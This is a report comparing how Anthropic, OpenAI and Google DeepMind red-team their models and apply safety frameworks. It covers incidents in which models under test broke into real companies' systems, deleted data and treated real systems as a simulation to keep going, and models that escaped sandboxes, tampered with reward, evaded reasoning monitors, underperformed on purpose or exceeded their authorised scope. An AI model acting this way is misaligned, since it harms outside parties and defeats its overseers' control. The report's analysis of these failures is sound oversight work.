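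Some results for Opus 5.5 were unflattering, but they did not delay its launch. When testers ran it as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate and dual-use security work, so both results may reflect a general willingness to help. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations but better on biological weapons.

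Anthropic says the model is still far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that, by its internal measures, AI has not led to a sustained doubling of the pace of development. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model got the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and that the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested it before release. The alignment tests had grown to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents because earlier tests had missed a serious problem.

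### The evaluations that reached real companies

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations without anyone directing them there. In the exercises, which an outside partner had built, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

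Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, reported a fourth incident. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. In one of those runs, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. It found nothing else as severe.

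The four cases involved seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The models behaved quite differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was fair game because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened over four runs of the same exercise.
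- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real.
- The early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. If it believed this, it mistook a real environment for a test, the opposite of the usual problem with evaluation awareness. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

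Anthropic changed its mind after editing the evidence in the transcript and re-running the model from points within it. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm. Anthropic still holds that the behaviour stayed within the assigned task and that no model tried to hide what it had done.

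#### What the tests had missed

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built a replica of such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The replica is a simulation, and the newer models took these actions only after writing that it was one, so their lower rate is hard to interpret.

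However, it fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, which reported "no new concerning alignment properties". That statement was defensible if read literally, since the faults were not new, but Anthropic had started reviewing its transcripts only the day before.

Detection failed as well as prediction. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest breach then known, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January case strengthens that criticism because it stayed hidden until August. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

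The Risk Report reflected the breaches. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August edition raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and a later Anthropic system card cites greater uncertainty after the incidents. The article presents another disclosure in the report as more serious. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats, a failure that red teams can miss because they assume the filters they attack are running.

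### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused training in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

The main addition is a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so it works as a kill switch for a single test. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real misled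 the monitor as well.

Anthropic also wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, testers must cut off internet access and check that it is off before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for unintended ways to complete it. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment, which may be false.

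To investigate the cause, researchers trained a model on 80 real RL environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused the July breaches, and Anthropic offers them only as a partial explanation. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use, so better monitors alone would not have been enough to remove those tasks.

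The same post describes the reassignment of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which began in the spring and was not a response to the breaches. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

### A red team that also makes the company's case

Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab and campaigns for regulation and a slower pace of development. Alarming demonstrations from the Frontier Red Team support that campaign and also promote Claude's capabilities. The autonomy job advertisement calls for recruits to produce "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap lists policy advocacy beside security, safeguards and alignment. A team with that brief has a reason to choose dramatic subjects and neglect dull ones, such as whether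 a contractor has left a test network connected.

In the team's defence, Anthropic also promises recruits that their work will inform the company's highest-level decisions, and a team close to senior leadership can bring worrying results to its attention. Other teams were responsible for the release evaluations described for Opus 4.6, so a bias in the Frontier Red Team's choice of subjects would not necessarily distort them. Anthropic also disclosed the July breaches under the Frontier Red Team's heading, although this did some harm to the company's reputation.

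Anthropic deserves some credit for that disclosure, but it came nine days after OpenAI's, and its explanation was more favourable than the evidence supported. The correction appeared under the Alignment heading. Anthropic blames the error on its wish to publish quickly, which is plausible. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the cause was haste or a bias towards the company's message, so METR's independent investigation of the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, is more useful than another internal review.

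## Internal red teams at OpenAI

OpenAI needs much the same kinds of testing as Anthropic, but it keeps reorganising the people who do it, most recently in the summer of 2026. Specialists in particular dangers estimate what a new model could help an attacker do, which OpenAI calls preparedness work. Alignment researchers study whether the model stays within its instructions. Other testers attack the safeguards around the finished product or the company's computer systems.

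### Who does the testing

OpenAI's Preparedness team judged whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Dylan Scandinaro ran it for about five months after OpenAI hired him from Anthropic. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story. OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson told the outlet that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

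In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams each look after one subject. The accounts differ only on whether those staff still amount to a Preparedness team. Either way, the work continues under Jain. Scandinaro has moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. As The Next Web points out, a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while a specialist who sits beside the engineers can influence what they build. But the old team was identifiable, so regulators and employees could hold it responsible for bad decisions. Splitting the work by subject also suits some dangers better than others. A biologist can assess a model's help with a pathogen without knowing much about networks. The July breach combined hacking skill, a model that exceeded its task, and a flaw in the sandbox,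 so a specialist in any one of those could have missed the danger.

Several senior people have also left. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as the company folded safety work back into its research division. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation in August. OpenAI had already dissolved two earlier safety groups, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Many of the people who built the tests are therefore no longer there to explain them, though this doesn't show that the tests got worse.

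OpenAI now relies heavily on its models to attack its own research systems. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. These models are a sensible choice because they are the systems the sandbox has to contain, but the approach works only if they really try.

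### Outside experts and automated attackers

OpenAI also recruits trusted outside experts from many fields for its Red Teaming Network, choosing them partly for their varied perspectives and experience, according to the company's undated description in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. As an example, OpenAI cites its work with more than 100 outside red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. For several months, they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training and with safeguards of differing maturity, so they could report faults in time for OpenAI to fix them.

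Choosing a broad range of testers is a good way to find harmful answers in a language that few employees can read. It helps less with testing a model that can break into well-defended computers, which requires a few people with rare skills and a lot of access. OpenAI's recent outside testing looks closer to this second kind. Four firms attacked Astra's safeguards before launch, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's "frontier assurances lead", defended that programme in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. It is unclear whether the Red Teaming Network still operates under its old name.

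OpenAI uses automated attackers such as GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its models and safeguards, fixes them, and then attacks again. During work on GPT-5.6, automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and the company extended its filters to cover them. With Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse, then tested it with its newest automated attackers. On the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving about one in twelve for the filters to catch.

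### The Preparedness Framework

How OpenAI responds to a bad result depends on its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach either of two levels, High or Critical.

OpenAI can sell a model rated below High without significant safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that a High rating requires OpenAI to tighten security, guard against misuse after release, and help outside defenders prepare. OpenAI must also protect itself against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when it uses the model heavily for its own research.

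A Critical rating affects development as well as release. OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "of all severity levels", in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
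- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the testers' evidence. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the process. OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which suggests that the group does not see every case. Since the July incident, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers.

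A release depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. Both objections came up again in 2026.

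### Whether the July models were already Critical

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, several critics argued that the models involved had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and a more capable, unreleased system. If the critics were right, OpenAI should have halted development until it had safeguards adequate for that level.

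Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that this was the plain reading of the framework, because the system had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked.

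OpenAI did not answer the question directly. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra was the first model it was designating Critical and that Astra had played no part in the July incident, which implies that OpenAI had not given that rating to either of the July models.

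The wording of the threshold allows both views. Johnson conceded that the flaws used in July might not have covered "all severity levels", and a break-in at one company is less than exploits for many hardened critical systems. The critics have a stronger case under the other route to Critical, an attack that a model devises from a high-level goal, because the agents had a test to pass and worked out the break-in themselves. But that case depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target and the attack as a novel strategy, and OpenAI both wrote and applies those terms. The public evidence makes the critics' reading plausible but doesn't prove it.

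Their complaint about the lower level is stronger. In February 2026, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping the required protection against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cyber. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. OpenAI would find it hard to repeat that defence for agents that reportedly operated on their own for days.

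OpenAI's account of its monitoring also supports the critics. The company acknowledged in August that it had concentrated monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run that involved tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for customers, but not in this test, would have prevented the incident.

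California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the number of incidents does not establish whether any model met the definition of Critical.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the framework more cautiously to Astra, tightening its controls on the model without waiting for proof of Critical cyber capability. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of new test results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

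By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. Besides succeeding against a hardened browser, Astra had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control. In a separate test that was supposed to use publicly known flaws, it discovered and used two that nobody had reported. OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold.

In the same announcement, the company declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it launched the model two days later. During August it had delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This may satisfy the framework, which allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified suitable standards. But OpenAI chose when to make the designation, and the required safeguards were ready by then. If the company can postpone a formal rating until it is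 ready to continue, a halt that begins with that rating is a weak constraint.

#### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

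OpenAI admitted that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 5 November post announcing GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for security work.

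The Critical rating therefore limited who could use one of Astra's abilities, while the model itself went on general sale. The version sold to ordinary customers can still have the dangerous ability, with trained refusals and filters meant to block its use. A jailbreak that got past both would undo much of the restriction, so the jailbreak tests are central to the release decision.

#### How good the alignment evidence was

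Besides being misused, a model like Astra could attack something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start to use it. Another new test examined what the model did after an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Astra also did much better than Sol on the decoy test based on the Hugging Face incident.

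On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised its account of these tests. It clarified which tests it had built after training, and how the decoy test related to the training and to the July incident. It also added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Readers needed that caution on launch day, when OpenAI was calling Astra its most aligned model.

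A forum commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues more broadly that counting flags on mundane simulated tasks cannot support general claims about a model's alignment, and it makes the same criticism of Anthropic. It welcomes OpenAI's decision to monitor Astra widely for misaligned behaviour. The objection is fair for general claims. A test that recreates the conditions of a real failure provides better evidence, but only about failures of that kind.

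Astra can sometimes evade this monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed a sabotage task unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results therefore show that Astra is able to evade monitoring, but not that it is inclined to. The ability still matters because OpenAI uses its strongest models to test its own sandboxes, and a model that can hide poor effort is less trustworthy in that role.

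OpenAI released Astra partly because it judged that better alignment outweighed weaker monitoring. But chain-of-thought monitoring is also one of the main ways to check alignment. OpenAI accepts that it needs methods that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

### The rewrite of the framework and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 18 August, after the first warning about Astra but before its release, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that most of the document dates from 2023, when the Critical thresholds described models that nobody had yet built. OpenAI's main reason for the rewrite was that building and testing a model inside the lab becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. The framework is used mainly to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it gives too little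 guidance on models that can do damage before anyone decides to release them.

OpenAI wants the new framework to combine its safeguards across training and deployment, and to reflect the environments models operate in. It insisted that the changes were not just a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. This is partly convincing, because Astra's test results would have strained the old framework anyway, but it was the breach that revealed the gap in monitoring.

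No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, but OpenAI has published some of what might go into one. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Staff would have to show that a run was safe enough to continue, whereas a capability threshold requires action only after somebody has found a danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

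OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for legal compliance, including with the EU's AI Act. It is easily mistaken for the rewrite, but it says the company will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why capability levels are not enough. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but in late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back, and included it among cases where it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

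Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised staying within scope as one of the improvements in the original Astra. A lab evidently cannot assume that a new model will behave as well as its predecessor, even when the name suggests a minor update. High and Critical ratings measure capability, so they would not have captured this problem, which concerned what the model tended to do.

This is the clearest case of OpenAI's internal tests keeping a finished model from the public, and withholding it presumably cost the company revenue. Outsiders can learn less from this case than from the release of Astra, because public accounts do not establish how often the model exceeded its scope or who made the final decision.

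## Internal red teams at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which had security engineers long before it had frontier models, so several groups across the company test Gemini. Google publishes a good deal about what these groups test for, but much less about who they are or whom they report to.

### Who tests Gemini

Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility staff study what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Google's company-wide AI Red Team attacks AI systems across the business, and security engineers protect the computers that store model weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for penetration tests, or mock attacks, on that infrastructure. For models with dangerous capabilities, it may include red-teaming that imitates well-resourced hacking groups.

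Internal and external red teams tested the misuse safeguards of Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model Google announced on 30 September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Software monitors a running model's reasoning and actions, and a dedicated response team handles the alerts, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents.

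Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed Google's safety post for Argon, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and Heather Adkins, the vice president for security engineering, responded for the company when a test went wrong. But Google doesn't name anyone in its framework who can stop a release. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and Google doesn't explain in the document whether this is a council, a committee or one executive. The governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate disputes.

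*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The objection is fair because, without a named body, outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a release are independent of the people who want to sell it, though naming one wouldn't guarantee good decisions.

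### The levels in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and the current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. The framework is built around critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe.

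For misuse, the levels measure "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets compared with having no generative AI. The main levels are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A tracked level covers smaller attacks.
- **Cyber:** the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on the same scale.
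- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls this level exploratory.
- **AI research:** at the lower critical level, use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. At the higher one, the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.
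- **Stealth and situational awareness:** a tracked level for models that might undermine human control.

Google checks a model against these levels before its first release outside the company. It relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific threats it has identified. It tries to run them with enough tools and computing power to show what people could build with the model. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

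Because a model might pass a critical level between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. In the cyber domain, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher but still fell short of the critical level, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google could no longer rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level.

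### What follows when a model reaches a level

An alert triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan usually means adding safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company end an alert on its own judgement.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google must support its assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case. Google also recommends a security level for the model's weights, using a scale from the RAND Corporation. It recommends security level "2+", meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models at the misuse levels, and security level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

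The framework gives Google several ways to meet these conditions. Google can accept lower security if that matches what others apply to similar models. It can also consider what is already on the market when judging the risk of a release, since withholding Gemini does little good if an equally capable rival has weaker safeguards. This reasoning holds for a single release, but if every lab followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

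OpenAI's Critical rating is supposed to halt development for a time. Google's framework does not require safeguards on a model's behaviour during "further development", although its security conditions still apply. Its misuse levels require those safeguards only for external release, while its research and misalignment levels also require them for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Read literally, the framework would probably not require them for a model being tested in a sandbox, as OpenAI's models were in July.

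According to thezvi, Google scanned and hardened its training environments for Argon and monitored the model's activity. The framework does not require these measures, so Google could stop taking them without violating it.

### Models that might resist control

None of the levels mentions a model that resists shutdown. The closest is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can discover and use relevant details of its own situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. That broad wording would cover a model able to evade shutdown.

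The level measures ability, so a model can reach it without ever having tried to escape. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses, considering the model's tendencies and the company's defences. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

That remedy works least well on the models that most need it. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but thezvi reports that the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance is useful because a model that must hide its reasoning has less capacity for a difficult attack. Google avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal because doing so might teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them.

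### Automated attacks through hidden instructions

Much of Gemini's exposure to attack comes from indirect prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier family of models, promoted their use in "new agentic workflows". Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the highest failure rate in the Gray Swan contest on hidden instructions.

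Automated red teaming suits this problem well because a program can check whether the agent carried out the forbidden action. A lab can therefore run the attacks continuously and repeat them on every new model version. Google used both human and automated red teaming on Argon.

In Google's tests, Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's for Astra, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the contest, which used different attacks and scenarios. The rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

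### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google first gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. These defenders and Google's own internal teams were to get a version without the cyber guardrails, because a model that refuses to discuss software flaws can't do much to help repair them. About two weeks later, Google opened the version with guardrails to paying subscribers and developers.

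The company said in September that it was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. Public accounts don't establish whether the red teams, the early testers or the government most influenced the timing.

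After testing, Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyber, the critical level for CBRN (because of biological information) and the tracked level for stealth. The framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level, not when it is approaching one. thezvi found Google's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing on this point.

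Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that Argon does not significantly accelerate the AI research process as a whole, but automates some components with humans still involved. These findings also matter inside Google because, before the general release, its engineers were using Argon for daily work such as debugging and moving large bodies of code, and Argon agents had applied memory savings across its data centres. Some of that work may come close to the framework's "high-risk" internal uses.

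The report is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also objects that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The shorter model card states that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but gives readers no way to judge how demanding those were. Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, and the evidence is mixed on how far this affected its behaviour. thezvi still considered Google's practical decisions reasonable, as he did those of the other two labs.

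### The breaches in a contractor's test

On 18 September 2026, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident. This happened during a test run by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model tries to retrieve information from the software of fictional companies.

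Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes two errors in the test set-up. The environment let the model reach the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In one run, the model guessed a password and entered that company's service. In two others, it searched for the name, found other companies' login details, and used them.

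Google said that the model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the systems were real, and that it did no harm. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. Google therefore did not regard the breaches as misalignment and saw no need to announce them. It made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google did not identify the model, saying only that it was not the latest.

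If Google's account is right, Gemini showed more restraint than Claude Mythos 5. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes a statement in which Adkins said the model believed the sites were within the scope of the test. Anthropic tested a similar explanation for Mythos 5 and then withdrew it. Press accounts of the Gemini case mention no comparable check, so Google's explanation is plausible but untested.

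#### What a lab hands over with the test

A specialist contractor may find problems that a lab's own staff overlook, and it has less interest in a flattering result. But a lab that hires one also hands over control of the sandbox. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed similar breaches linked to Irregular's tests, so one contractor's mistakes exposed outsiders to several labs' models.

Irregular told the affected labs about the fault in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), about two months after the Gemini runs. Irregular says it has fixed all the known issues, and Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Anthropic's public response went further and included written rules for its outside testers.

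Google's framework is little help in a case like the one in May. It lets the company skip the full capability assessment for "low-risk" releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. That exemption makes sense if the danger is that testers will misuse the model, but there the testers were trustworthy and the model itself caused the trouble. The framework's provision for informing governments would not have applied unless the model had reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety.

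### How the three labs compare

Google discloses less than Anthropic or OpenAI about who makes the decisions, and it was slower to disclose its breaches. Anthropic published its first three breaches within about a week of starting to look for them. Google confirmed its breaches about four months after they happened, and only because a newspaper had found out about them.

Google DeepMind's record on publishing test results has improved. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke its public commitments. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists cards for models as minor as image and music generators, and the Argon report is longer than Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August. Google's framework is also unusually explicit about the conditions under which Google will accept a risk, including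 those that favour Google.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and used varied outside testers. The grades date from July, before the Argon report and before Google's breaches became public.

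| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test teams** | Frontier Red Team; separate alignment, safeguards and release-testing staff | Specialists in cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement; automated attackers | DeepMind safety and responsibility staff; Google's AI Red Team; security engineers |
| **Reporting line** | Frontier Red Team sits in the Anthropic Institute, under Jack Clark | Research leaders report to Saachi Jain, head of safety | Not given in the framework |
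| **Framework** | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 series | Preparedness Framework, version 2; rewrite announced | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 |
| **Who can block a release** | The chief executive, advised by the Responsible Scaling Officer (by thezvi's account) | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | An unnamed "governance function" |
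| **What it publishes** | System cards, regular Risk Reports, reviews of its own incidents | System cards, reports on incidents and safeguards | Model cards, framework reports, a long safety report for Argon; confirmed its breaches only after press coverage |

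## How a lab stops a running model or training run

When a red team or a monitor finds that a model is doing harm, lab staff look for the smallest action that will stop it. Cutting power to the whole data centre would end the harm but also stop every other job there. Staff have several narrower options, each of which leaves something running.

### Why there is no single plug

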